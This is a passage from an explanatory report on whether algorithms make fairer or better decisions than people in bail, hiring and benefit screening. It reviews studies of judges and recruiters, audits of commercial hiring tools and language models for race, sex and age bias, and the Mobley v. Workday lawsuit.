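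Judges released almost half of the 1 percent of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released missed a court date. That looks like a serious mistake, but nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done, which is the problem of selective labels again. The team got around part of it by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, although courts give them similar cases. An invented example shows how this helps:

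1. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A strict judge with similar cases releases 80, and 14 of them miss court.
2. Researchers take the lenient judge's 90 released defendants and imagine jailing the 10 with the highest predicted risk.
3. The other 80 really did go home, so the researchers know what they did. If only 10 of them missed court, the model beat the strict judge by 10 to 14 while jailing the same number of people.

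This method can simulate jailing more people, but not releasing those whom even lenient judges jail, because researchers can't observe what those defendants would have done if released. To simulate a complete policy, the team assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same records. This assumption is too optimistic if judges notice warning signs in the courtroom that aren't in the file. The gains shrank but did not disappear when the team assumed that jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggested.

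In the simulation, the model cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent with no change in the number of people jailed. Alternatively, it cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in missed court dates. The effect on race depended on how the court used the model:

| Who goes to jail | Fall in missed court dates | Black share of people jailed |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual choices | – | 57% |
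| Highest predicted risk first | 24.7% | 60% |
| Highest risk first, with racial shares kept at the judges' level | 24.6% | 57% |
| Highest risk first, with equal release rates for every race | 23.0% | 49% |

Ranking defendants by risk alone would have slightly increased the Black share of people in jail. The improvement in racial shares came from an extra rule, which someone would have had to choose and which reduced accuracy only slightly. That rule sets different cut-offs by race, so it would have to meet the strictest constitutional test. A court could avoid this difficulty by using the model without that rule to jail fewer people. Far fewer Black defendants would then go to jail, even if their share of those jailed stayed about the same.

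The team also trained a model to predict what the judges themselves would decide, and it did better than the real judges. The model leaves out a judge's inconsistency, so some of the gain from an algorithm may come from consistency alone. In a later study, described in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. The case for an algorithm is stronger for those judges than for colleagues who predict well.

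### Tests in shops and call centres

Employers used simple scoring systems long before language models. *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (Autor and Scarborough, 2008) studied a national retailer whose 1,363 stores switched from informal screening to a computer-scored test over about a year. Because stores switched at different times, the study could compare hiring with and without the test during the same months.

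The test had no measurable effect on the stores' minority hiring, even though minority applicants did worse on it. Median tenure, or how long a typical new employee stayed, rose by more than 10 percent, with similar gains for minority and other workers.

If store managers' informal judgments already put minority applicants lower on average, by about as much as the test did, the test would give managers better information about individuals without lowering their opinion of the group. Autor and Scarborough consider it most plausible that the test and the managers were both unbiased, but minority hiring could also have stayed unchanged if both shared the same bias. Either way, the result is evidence that a test can improve hiring without harming minority applicants, though this test did not make the stores' workforce more diverse.

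*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examines how managers hired when they had test scores but could ignore them. Fifteen firms with low-skilled service jobs introduced a test that sorted applicants into broad categories by promise. Tenure was again the measure of quality, and workers hired with the test stayed about 15 percent longer. Managers who overruled the test more often made worse hires from similar pools of applicants. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, rather than because they know something it missed. "Biased" here covers any preference that leads to worse hires, such as a liking for talkative people, so the result doesn't show whether managers treated women or minorities unfairly.

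Aaron Chalfin and colleagues applied a similar idea to public employees in 2016. They predicted misconduct among police officers whom Philadelphia had hired in the 1990s, and estimated that replacing the riskiest tenth with average officers would reduce police shootings by about 5 percent. For teachers, they predicted how much pupils would learn and compared the model's ranking with head teachers' ratings. Using the model to decide which teachers to replace would have raised pupils' test scores slightly more than using the ratings. Only the teacher analysis compares a model directly with human judgments of the same people, because the police model could rank only officers the department had already chosen. The paper is about the quality of workers, so it does not show whether such models would change the racial or sex balance of either workforce.

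### How recruiters' inconsistency can help a model

An algorithm can select more minority candidates than the people whose decisions it learned from if those people were inconsistent. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) explains this with a mathematical model of hiring.

A recruiter chooses one of two candidates for an interview. One belongs to a type that the recruiter dislikes but that is more likely to pass. The recruiter usually picks the other one, but mood, weather or a football result sometimes changes the decision. The records show only whether each candidate got a job offer, and a candidate without an interview counts as a failure. If the recruiter picks the disliked type with probability q, and the two types pass with probabilities p₁ and p₀, the recorded success rates are

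disliked type: q × p₁

favoured type: (1 − q) × p₀

Suppose the disliked type passes 60 percent of the time and the favoured type 30 percent. If the recruiter picks the disliked type in 40 percent of cases, the recorded rates are 0.24 (0.4 × 0.6) for the disliked type and 0.18 (0.6 × 0.3) for the favoured type. A model trained on these records would choose the disliked type every time, which is the better choice. If the recruiter picks the disliked type in only 20 percent of cases, the rates are 0.12 and 0.24, and the model would never choose it. With these pass rates, the model corrects the recruiter's bias if the recruiter picks the disliked type more than a third of the time, and worsens it if the share is lower.

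Cowgill tested the theory at a large company hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm on past applications to predict who would pass its interviews. In the trial, the algorithm overrode experienced screeners for randomly chosen candidates. Other employees then interviewed the candidates without knowing how they had been selected.

Candidates picked only by the algorithm were 14 percent more likely to pass and get an offer than those picked by both the algorithm and the screeners. They were also 18 percent more likely to accept, and once hired they were more productive by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. The algorithm increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral from an employee. As the theory predicts, the benefits were greatest among candidates whom screeners had usually rejected but judged inconsistently.

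This is strong evidence about quality, because the company randomised who made the decision and then tested the candidates itself. The evidence on fairness is weaker, because the interviewers could see a candidate's sex and often their race, and any bias they had would have affected the label. The algorithm still brought in more minority candidates than the screeners did, but it might have brought in even more with a fairer label.

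### Interviewing people to find out how good they are

Recruiters' inconsistency gives employers information by accident. An employer can get the same information deliberately by interviewing some applicants of a kind it knows little about. Computer scientists call this exploration, as opposed to exploitation, which is choosing applicants who resemble past successes.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2021), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built a résumé-screening algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty:

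score = predicted chance of being hired + bonus for uncertainty

Suppose a firm has interviewed 900 applicants with a familiar background and hired 90, or 10 percent. It has interviewed only 25 with an unfamiliar background and hired 2, or 8 percent. An ordinary model ranks the familiar background first. The standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to have shifted an estimate, is 1 percentage point for the familiar background and 5.4 points for the unfamiliar one. If a model adds one standard error to each hiring rate as a bonus, the scores are 11.0 and 13.4, so the unfamiliar applicants get the next interviews.

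If the firm interviews 400 more of these applicants and still hires 8 percent, the standard error falls to 1.3 points and their score to 9.3, so the familiar background moves back to the top. If it hires 14 percent of the 400, their score stays well above 11, and the firm has found good people it would have missed with the ordinary model, which would have kept selecting familiar applicants for interviews.

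The team compared three ways of choosing whom to interview for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 firm: the firm's own screeners, an ordinary model that learned from past successes, and the model with the exploration bonus. Both models learned from whether interviewed applicants were hired, and both chose applicants who were more likely to be hired than those the screeners chose. Black and Hispanic applicants made up about one in ten of the screeners' choices, a far smaller share of the ordinary model's, and more than one in five of the exploring model's.

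The firm did not use either model. Li and colleagues estimated the results from past applications, partly by comparing strict and lenient screeners, much as the bail study compared judges. The exploring model gives up some immediate accuracy to learn more, so an agency that fills three posts a year would have few later decisions in which to use what the model learned. In the United States, including race among the features that make an applicant count as unfamiliar also raises a legal difficulty, because the bonus then depends partly on race.

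### AI in the interview

Recent experiments have moved from résumés to interviews, where discrimination can be as large as it is when employers choose whom to interview. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States. Applicants recorded answers to five standard questions. A commercial AI tool and professional recruiters then separately scored 1,019 of these interviews on the same criteria.

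The tool used only a transcript, while the recruiters watched or listened to the recordings. Its maker had trained it on more than 125,000 interviews, each scored by two or three expert raters for skills such as communication and adaptability. The training labels were therefore human judgments, though more careful ones than quick decisions to accept or reject somebody.

About 59 percent of the people interviewed were men, and 32 percent belonged to minorities underrepresented in technology, mainly Black and Hispanic people. Men made up 62.9 percent of the recruiters' top quarter and 48.1 percent of the tool's, while these minorities made up 30.3 percent of the recruiters' top quarter and 37.4 percent of the tool's. The larger gap between recruiters and the tool in the top tenth is misleading, because recruiters gave so many people the same high score that their "top tenth" contained the same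 candidates as their top quarter.

Shortlisting more women does not by itself make the tool fairer. At these shares, the recruiters selected women at about 0.85 times the rate of men, which passes the four-fifths rule, while the tool selected men at about 0.64 times the rate of women, which fails it. These ratios are only a rough check because they combine three jobs with very different proportions of women. Whether the tool corrected a bias against women or introduced one against men depends on which candidates would have done the jobs better.

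Avery and colleagues could not observe that, because they did not follow applicants into the advertised jobs. Instead, they used LinkedIn profiles to check whether applicants had found a new job or role a year later. Applicants who scored one standard deviation higher with the tool were about 7 percentage points more likely to have done so, compared with about 4 points for the recruiters' scores. When the researchers considered both scores together, the recruiters' scores improved the prediction very little, though the difference in predictive power between the two was significant only at the weaker 10 percent level. Neither score predicted individual outcomes well, since the tool's score accounted for only 2 percent of the variation in who found a new job.

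Using a new job as the measure of quality has another problem. Most of the largest American companies use this tool, so some applicants with high scores may have found work because their next employer used it too. The scores predicted success about equally well for men and women, and for the different racial groups. But that does not show that men and women with the same score were equally successful, which a check for bias would need to establish.

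The recruiters showed clearer weaknesses, as their scores drifted over the day and their later scores for a candidate stayed close to their first. But there were only four recruiters, and they saw or heard the candidates, while the tool did not. Hiding applicants' faces and voices may therefore explain some of the difference, and an agency could do that without AI by giving its recruiters transcripts.

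Many applicants also dropped out when they had to record an interview. Only 40 percent completed it, whereas 85 percent responded when they just had to confirm that they were still interested. Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete the interview, and a tool that favours women on the shortlist can't select those who have dropped out. Telling applicants that AI would assess them, instead of people, made no clear difference to how many finished. But in an earlier project, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci found that AI assessment narrowed the gap between men and women in completing applications. They also found that human evaluators who saw the AI's scores stopped rating women lower than men.

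In other experiments, AI conducts the interview and people make the hiring decision. In a 2025 trial, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer or a choice between them. Human recruiters judged every interview. AI interviews led to 12 percent more job offers and 17 percent more people still in the job after a month, and applicants reported sex discrimination about half as often. By their own account, applicants were treated more fairly, but this doesn't show that they had equal chances of an offer.

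Ada Aka and colleagues randomly assigned 37,000 applicants for junior developer jobs to either ordinary résumé screening or an AI-led interview. In the final human interview, 53 percent of the applicants selected through the AI interview passed, compared with 29 percent of those selected through résumé screening. The AI route also tended to select younger applicants with less experience. Older applicants already face one of the largest penalties in hiring, so an agency that checked such a system only for race and sex bias could miss harm to them.

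### Is a biased algorithm easier to catch?

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that an algorithm's bias may be easier to find and fix than an official's, even where the algorithm is no fairer. An official who rejects an applicant can give a sincere reason that played little part in the decision. Showing the same official the same file again under a different name would not give a reliable comparison. An algorithm's developers have to choose the outcome to predict, the past cases to train on and the features to use, and each choice can leave a record. An investigator can also change one detail in 10,000 applications and run them again in an afternoon.

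A central condition of the argument is that the law must require agencies and their suppliers to keep the data, code and training records for their models, and to let investigators examine them. Obermeyer's team found the cause of the bias in the hospital algorithm because it had the scores, the inputs and the patients' later health. Without such access, an applicant rejected by a supplier's secret model knows no more about why than one rejected by an official, and the same model may be rejecting people at hundreds of offices.

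Even with access, an investigator can still miss bias by running the wrong test. Many audits compare groups after adjusting for every recorded fact. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) explains why this fails for algorithms that leave out race. In the two-district example, the model scored applicants only by where they lived. An audit that adjusted for district would therefore find no bias, despite the 60-point gap in invitations between two equally qualified groups.

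Their alternative first uses all the recorded facts to predict the outcome that justifies the decision, such as an applicant's productivity. It then compares how often people with the same prediction but from different groups get a favourable decision. District now counts only as far as it predicts productivity. In this example it doesn't predict productivity at all, so the 60-point gap reappears.

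Jung and colleagues applied the method to human decisions, using 2.2 million stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44 percent of the white pedestrians they stopped, compared with 57 percent of Black and 58 percent of Hispanic pedestrians. Adjusting for every recorded fact reduced the gap to 3 or 4 percentage points, but among people equally likely to be carrying a weapon, it was about 15 points. The usual adjustment had hidden most of the gap because it controlled for reasons such as "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for minority pedestrians but which did little to predict whether someone had a weapon.

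The method can therefore detect bias in people's decisions as well as in algorithms' decisions, but it is easier to use on algorithms. Police officers noticed things that they never wrote down, so the team had to calculate how wrong its risk estimates could be before the result changed. Large gaps remained even when the estimates were off by an average of half the overall rate at which frisks found weapons. An algorithm uses only recorded information, although outcomes may still be missing for the people it turned away.

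Publishing an algorithm's weights is a poor substitute for testing its decisions. The algorithm in Cowgill's trial gave inexperience a negative weight, but inexperienced candidates still did better under it if human screeners penalised inexperience more heavily. An inspector who read only the weights would have concluded that the algorithm harmed those candidates.

### What the successful systems had in common

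The clearest gains in quality came from models that predicted what happened after the decision, such as whether a defendant returned to court, a worker stayed or a candidate passed a blind interview. The AI interview tool is a partial exception because it learned from people's ratings, but those ratings came from several experts who scored specific skills without having to choose anyone, rather than from one official's past decisions.

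The successful systems also had information about people whom the usual decision-maker would have turned down. This information came from lenient judges in New York and inconsistent screeners in Cowgill's company, while Li's exploring model was designed to collect it. The ordinary model in Li's study also had a reasonable label, but it kept selecting the kinds of people it already had data on, which disadvantaged minority applicants.

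Better prediction did not automatically bring a fairer split between groups. In the shops, where managers may have had little bias to remove, minority hiring stayed the same. In the bail simulation, the racial gap narrowed only when the researchers added a rule to narrow it. An agency that wants both better prediction and a fairer split has to measure its officials' decisions first, then check the algorithm's effect on each group separately from its effect on quality.

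These conditions are harder to meet in some public decisions than in others. A benefits office can find out whether a payment was wrong by investigating a random sample of claims. It has no comparable way to learn whether a rejected disability claimant could have worked, because a person who finds no job may have been too ill or just unlucky. Personnel offices can track the people they hire, but a small agency might need years to collect enough cases, and by then the job may have changed.

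## What do tests of current AI hiring tools find?

Most of the algorithms that researchers compared with human decision-makers served a single organisation or existed only in a simulation. Employers now buy screening tools from a few suppliers or ask an LLM to assess applicants, and tests of these tools give mixed results. One widely used game-based test recommended Black applicants much less often than others in about a tenth of the jobs that researchers could check. Most recent LLMs slightly favour Black and female applicants when asked whom to call back, but at least one of them suggests higher pay for men.

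### A games test used by 156 employers

The company pymetrics screened applicants by how they played short online games, which are meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. Bommasani and colleagues obtained its records from December 2018 to December 2022. They cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions. The screening worked like this:

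1. The employer chose at least 50 of its current employees in the role, and pymetrics recorded how they played the games.
2. The company trained a model to tell these employees' play from that of random people in its database.
3. Each applicant played 12 or 16 games, and the model gave a score between 0 and 1.
4. An applicant who scored above 0.5 counted as "recommended". Employers were unlikely to look at the rest, since the average position drew 2,404 applications.

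The label here is "already works in this job", which is neither an official's judgement of an applicant nor a measure of performance. If an employer's past hiring favoured a racial group that tends to play the games differently, game play can act as a proxy for race. Pymetrics knew of this risk and tried to remove bias from each model before using it. In a study that the company paid for, outside researchers confirmed that it had done so for the seven models they inspected.

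Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. A pooled ratio like this can pass even if one job has a serious disparity. Suppose ten jobs each attract 100 white and 100 Black applicants. The tool recommends 60 white and 55 Black applicants in each of nine jobs, and 60 and 30 in the tenth. The pooled rates are 60 and 52.5 percent, a ratio of 0.88, although the ratio in the tenth job is only 0.5.

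Bommasani's team could check 772 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants. They found it in 10.6 percent of those positions after correcting for multiple tests, and in 17.6 percent without the correction. The corrected figure was 5.3 percent for Asian applicants and 0.5 percent for white applicants. About 26 percent of Black applicants' applications went to the affected positions. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most recommended group, about 41,000 more applications would have gone forward.

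The team's article for a general audience, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, instead explains the pooling problem with a hypothetical tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. This is possible, but dilution is the more likely explanation because so few positions showed adverse impact on white applicants.

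The article also says the tools increase racial bias, but its evidence doesn't establish that. The team had no data on whom these employers would have chosen without the games, or on how well anyone would have done the job, so the unequal outcomes it found may or may not reflect unequal treatment of equally able people. The paper's comparison with an experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters has the same problem. That experiment sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7 percent of positions. This figure can't be compared directly with the 10.6 percent, because the fictitious applicants were equally qualified by design and nobody knows whether the pymetrics applicants were.

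About 60 percent of applicants did not state their race, so the true number of affected positions could well be higher. The records also end in 2022, a few months after another company bought pymetrics. They are the best evidence about a commercial tool in everyday use, but they don't show how the same games perform now, and they aren't evidence about LLMs.

### Rejected by every employer

People who applied for several jobs through pymetrics did not always get a separate judgement for each one. The company kept an applicant's game results on file for 330 days and reused them for each new application. In 42 cases, different employers shared the same model, so a rejection by one was automatically a rejection by the other.

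Ten percent of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them, as were 4 percent of those who applied to ten. For a rough comparison, if applicants had an independent 42 percent chance of rejection at each position, which was the average rate, about 3 percent would be rejected from all four and fewer than 1 in 1,000 from all ten. Bommasani's team used each position's actual rejection rate and also found that far more people were rejected from every position they applied to than chance would produce.

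The team attributes the excess to employers' reliance on one supplier. It points out that total rejection in Kline's experiment was no more common than independent decisions would predict. But Kline and his colleagues wrote their résumés to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ. Employers using unrelated methods might all reject someone who would struggle in most of the jobs they apply for. The excess in the pymetrics data probably reflects both the shared supplier and differences between applicants. The team acknowledges that it could not measure applicants' quality.

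A simulation makes the supplier's role more plausible. The team had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. The team then simulated applications to the kinds of jobs that similar people had applied for. An applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 1 in 1,000, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

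### Fourteen language models and one question

LLMs are easier to test, because anyone can send them the same résumé under two names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models this way, using about 6,000 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs. They built 24,024 pairs of profiles. The two profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. Each model was told to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether it would call the applicant back. They then compared men's and women's names the same way in 13 of the models.

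The table gives results for eight of the models, in percentage points. A positive number means the model favoured white or male names. The numbers in brackets could be due to chance, given how many models the team tested.

| Model | Released | Share called back | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | (−0.35) | −5.80 |
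| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 40% | (−0.37) | (−0.03) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | (−0.14) | (+0.11) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5 was the only model that clearly favoured white names, and the only one that clearly favoured men. Of the 13 later models, seven clearly favoured Black names and six showed no clear gap. Nine of the 12 later models tested on sex clearly favoured women.

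Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to make models fairer first overshot and then improved. The three OpenAI models in the table fit that account, since the first favours white names, the second favours Black names and the third shows no clear gap. But GPT-3.5 is the only 2023 model in the panel, so it is the panel's only evidence that models of that generation favoured white names. GLM-5.1, the newest model, also has one of the larger gaps, which does not suggest steady progress towards neutrality.

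Most of these gaps are much smaller than those employers produce. Across correspondence experiments, ethnic minority applicants get about two thirds as many positive replies as others. The largest racial gap in Gao's audit was in Llama 3.1 8B, which called back applicants with white names about 93 percent as often as those with Black names. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which at its overall callback rate called back about 22 percent of men and 28 percent of women, a ratio of 0.79. That is low enough to count as adverse impact against men.

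GPT-3.5's gap is harder to compare with that of human employers. It is larger in percentage points than the 1.6-point gap that Gao's team cites from Kline's experiment, but GPT-3.5 called back nearly everyone, while the employers in that experiment called back about a quarter of applicants. The employers' gap was larger relative to callbacks, but GPT-3.5's was larger relative to rejections, since it rejected applicants with Black names about 25% more often than those with white names.

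Names can also affect a model's answers when the average gap is near zero. GPT-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave the two applicants different answers in 2,803 pairs, or about one in nine. It favoured the white name in 1,382 of these and the Black name in 1,421, so the average gap almost vanished. Some of the differences may arise because models can answer the same request differently each time. In the rest, the model was reacting to particular names in a way that had little to do with race. An applicant who loses an interview because of her name has reason to complain even if race played no part, though discrimination law may not help her.

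The test also gave the models less information than a real screening would. They received the employer, job title, location and date, but not the duties or the criteria. An agency that followed Kupor's advice would give the model its rating plan, which should reduce guesswork. The panel stops in April 2026 and consists largely of small or cheap models, so it doesn't cover the most capable ones available at the end of the year.

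### Why other audits disagree

Other audits have found that models favour men, women, white applicants or Black applicants, and the results sometimes differ even for the same model. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers ask.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models estimate salaries rather than choose whom to call back. They took 2,484 anonymous résumés and made 12 versions of each, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by between 1 and 2.8 percent. GPT-4o-mini, which called back more women in Gao's audit, estimated salaries $899 higher for men when told to act as an ordinary recruiter.

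*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found the same split in older models such as GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2. Overall, the models were 14 percent more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but most of them offered her lower pay. The average pay difference was under 3 cents on the dollar. This matters less for an agency with fixed pay scales than for a firm that negotiates salaries, but the agency might still use a model to suggest a starting grade.

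Keita's versions of the résumés differed in wording as well as name. A woman might be described as an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and a man as a "technical" professional and "technical lead". Real references often describe women and men in these terms, but a technical lead may earn more regardless of gender. To separate the two effects, the team put men's names on the women's descriptions and women's names on the men's for 300 résumés. The male wording raised the estimate in all four models, whether they were told to act as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior expert with fairness training. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of the four models in the recruiter role, but in only one in the expert role. Where the name and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap.

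Removing only the name would leave such descriptions in place, and in this experiment they influenced the models more reliably than the name did.

Changing a model's instructions does not reliably reduce bias. In Keita's tests, describing the model as a trained expert widened the overall gap between men and women in some models and narrowed it in others. Gerszberg and colleagues told models to evaluate candidates fairly and uphold diversity, and separately asked them to give reasons. Neither instruction consistently reduced bias, but asking for reasons made models 15 to 40 percent less likely to hire anyone.

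Keita's team reviews an earlier experiment by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, who added realistic details about the employer to the prompt in 2025. With those details, simple warnings against bias stopped working, and gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared in favour of Black and female candidates. The largest gap was four times the largest racial gap in Gao's audit. In another 2025 audit, a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave women higher marks but Black men lower ones. Gao's racial averages combine Black men and Black women, so they could hide a similar penalty for Black men.

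### How the form of the answer changes the result

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four recent models on the same résumés while varying how the models had to answer. They started with résumés that met every requirement for 14 Indian jobs, then removed required qualifications or added desirable ones. They therefore knew which version was stronger and could check whether a model's answers reflected the difference.

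Scores out of 100 reflected the changes better than yes-or-no answers did. For a software job, one model's average score fell from 72 to 59.5 when the résumé lost three required qualifications, but the model still shortlisted it every time. A yes-or-no test can miss bias for the same reason. If removing three required qualifications doesn't change a model's answer, changing the name is unlikely to, even if it lowers the score by several points. The bias would then affect the results if an agency later ranked applicants by score.

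When the models compared two résumés, the order strongly affected their choice. All four chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, chose the weaker résumé more than half the time when the stronger one came first. With four résumés, the strongest did best when it came last.

The effect of order does not bias a tool against any group if the order is random. But a personnel office might submit applications alphabetically or by date of arrival, and surnames and application dates can differ between groups. The office can correct for this with little effort by running each comparison in both orders and counting a win only if the answer stays the same.

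Roy's team also tested surnames associated with India's protected castes and tribes, and a set of American surnames, and found little or no bias on average. Individual scores could still differ sharply. For the same weakened résumé for a software job, GPT-oss-120b gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78. Some of the other large differences favoured the protected group. The team picked these cases after seeing the results, so they are not evidence of bias against either group, but a 23-point difference would matter to the applicant with the lower score.

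### Stereotypes in models that pass direct tests

In 2025, Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test for AI models. The original test measures response speed, which means little for software, so they asked models to pair words with names or groups, and then to choose between people from different groups for a role or task. Models that rejected stereotypes when asked directly about race and sex often made stereotyped pairings and choices. Keita and colleagues, summarizing the study, write that such models "still show stereotype biases when comparing two candidates".

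Developers train models to respond well to recognisable questions about prejudice, but an unusual task may fall outside that training. This differs from a person hiding a prejudice out of politeness, because a model has no private feeling to hide.

Forced choices also exaggerate weak associations. If a model assigns a 51% probability to naming the man as supervisor and 49% to naming the woman, and always gives its more likely answer, it will name the man every time. A cut-off can similarly turn a small gap in scores into a large gap in selection. When one candidate is clearly better qualified, such a small difference in probability may not affect the outcome. Bai's results are therefore a reason to test comparisons between similar candidates, but they do not estimate how many applicants a screening tool would treat unfairly.

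### Age, faces and voices

The two largest résumé audits above kept age constant, so neither can show whether a model would reject a 58-year-old more often than a 30-year-old. Gao's paired applicants were the same age, and Keita's 12 versions of each résumé shared an age band. In 2025, Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues found that ChatGPT described women as younger and less experienced than men when it wrote résumés, and gave older men the highest marks when it rated résumés. Age and sex evidently interact, so a test that varied age only for men could miss a penalty on older women.

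It is easy to change a single fact on a résumé, but harder to change a face or voice without changing anything else. In 2021 journalists at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested a tool that inferred personality from short videos. An actress gave the same answers with and without glasses or a headscarf, and her scores changed. Adding a bookshelf to the background of a video also changed the result. The journalists tested only one product, several years ago, but their test is simple and an agency could repeat it before buying a tool.

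HireVue, a large supplier of video interviews, announced in the same year that it had stopped analysing applicants' facial expressions. Tools that use only words, like the transcript-based one Avery's team tested, do not assess appearance directly, but they depend on speech-to-text software, which may make more mistakes with some accents or with deaf speakers. In 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint for a deaf Indigenous woman who had missed a promotion at the software company Intuit after a HireVue interview. The complaint alleges that the tool disadvantaged her because of how she speaks. The companies deny this.

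### Tools in public agencies

Bommasani and colleagues report that eight of the ten largest US federal agencies were using HireVue's algorithms in May 2023. The figure comes from a trade publication and does not show which jobs the software was used for, how many applicants it scored, or whether officials relied on the scores. It does suggest that people who apply to several agencies could be rejected repeatedly because one supplier's software assesses all their applications, even if they think of the agencies as separate employers.

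A shared supplier matters more for a public body than for a firm. Someone rejected by one bank can apply to another, but some careers, such as border control or benefits administration, exist almost entirely within government. Agencies could reduce the risk of shutting people out of these careers by letting applicants retake an assessment, or by having officials read a random sample of rejected applications. Reading the sample would also provide outcomes for people the tool would normally exclude.

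Services Australia, the agency that pays most of the country's benefits, filled promotions in 2021–22 through a process that included automated tests and self-recorded video answers. The independent Merit Protection Commissioner, whose office reviews public service promotions, overturned several of the decisions. Its reviewers assess whether an unsuccessful applicant was a better candidate than the person promoted. The reversals are evidence that the process overlooked good candidates, but not that it overlooked more of them from one group than another. They were possible because existing staff had a right of review, which outside applicants usually lack.

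### What the Workday lawsuit has established

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the most closely watched legal test of these tools, the court has so far made no finding that the software discriminates. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools blocked him from more than 100 jobs. The case involves three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job advertisement, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters.

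The rulings have concerned who may sue and on what grounds:

- In May 2025 the court let other older applicants join the age claim, but only provisionally and without deciding whether the tools had harmed them. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that Workday could present its evidence after the two sides had exchanged documents.
- In early 2026 Workday argued that federal age law does not protect job applicants, as opposed to employees, from disparate impact. According to HR Dive, two federal appeals courts had taken that view, while the California court hearing the case had taken the opposite one in 2017.
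- In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the discrimination claims, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. A court considering such a request assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the refusal does not confirm them. The law firm Duane Morris likewise stresses that this was not a final ruling on the merits.

The plaintiffs suing Workday want to represent nationwide classes of applicants on claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to reject the proposed classes and break up the existing age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments.

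Workday says it "made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge, because employers choose whether to switch on each feature and whom to reject. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the case. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the company had to hand over contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

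Workday also points out, less persuasively, that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used one of the features and from nearly 500 that did not. Most job applications end that way. A useful comparison would measure how much less often older applicants advance than younger ones at employers with a feature switched on, and at similar employers without it. A larger gap where the feature was on would support the plaintiffs, and equal gaps would support Workday. Without ages in the data, either side would have to estimate them from something like graduation dates to make this comparison.

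Judge Rita Lin is due to hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027. The hearing will address whether the applicants can sue as a group, not whether the software treated them unfairly.

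## What happened when governments screened benefit claims with algorithms?

Benefits agencies have mostly used algorithms to choose which claims to check, and several of these systems singled out some groups more than others. Few agencies measured their staff's choices first, so it is usually impossible to tell whether officials would have done better. Amsterdam did measure them, and found that its caseworkers and its first model were biased against opposite groups. Independent evaluations of systems in use are rare, as *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes, so most of the evidence comes from a handful of cases.

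### Amsterdam's attempt to improve on its caseworkers

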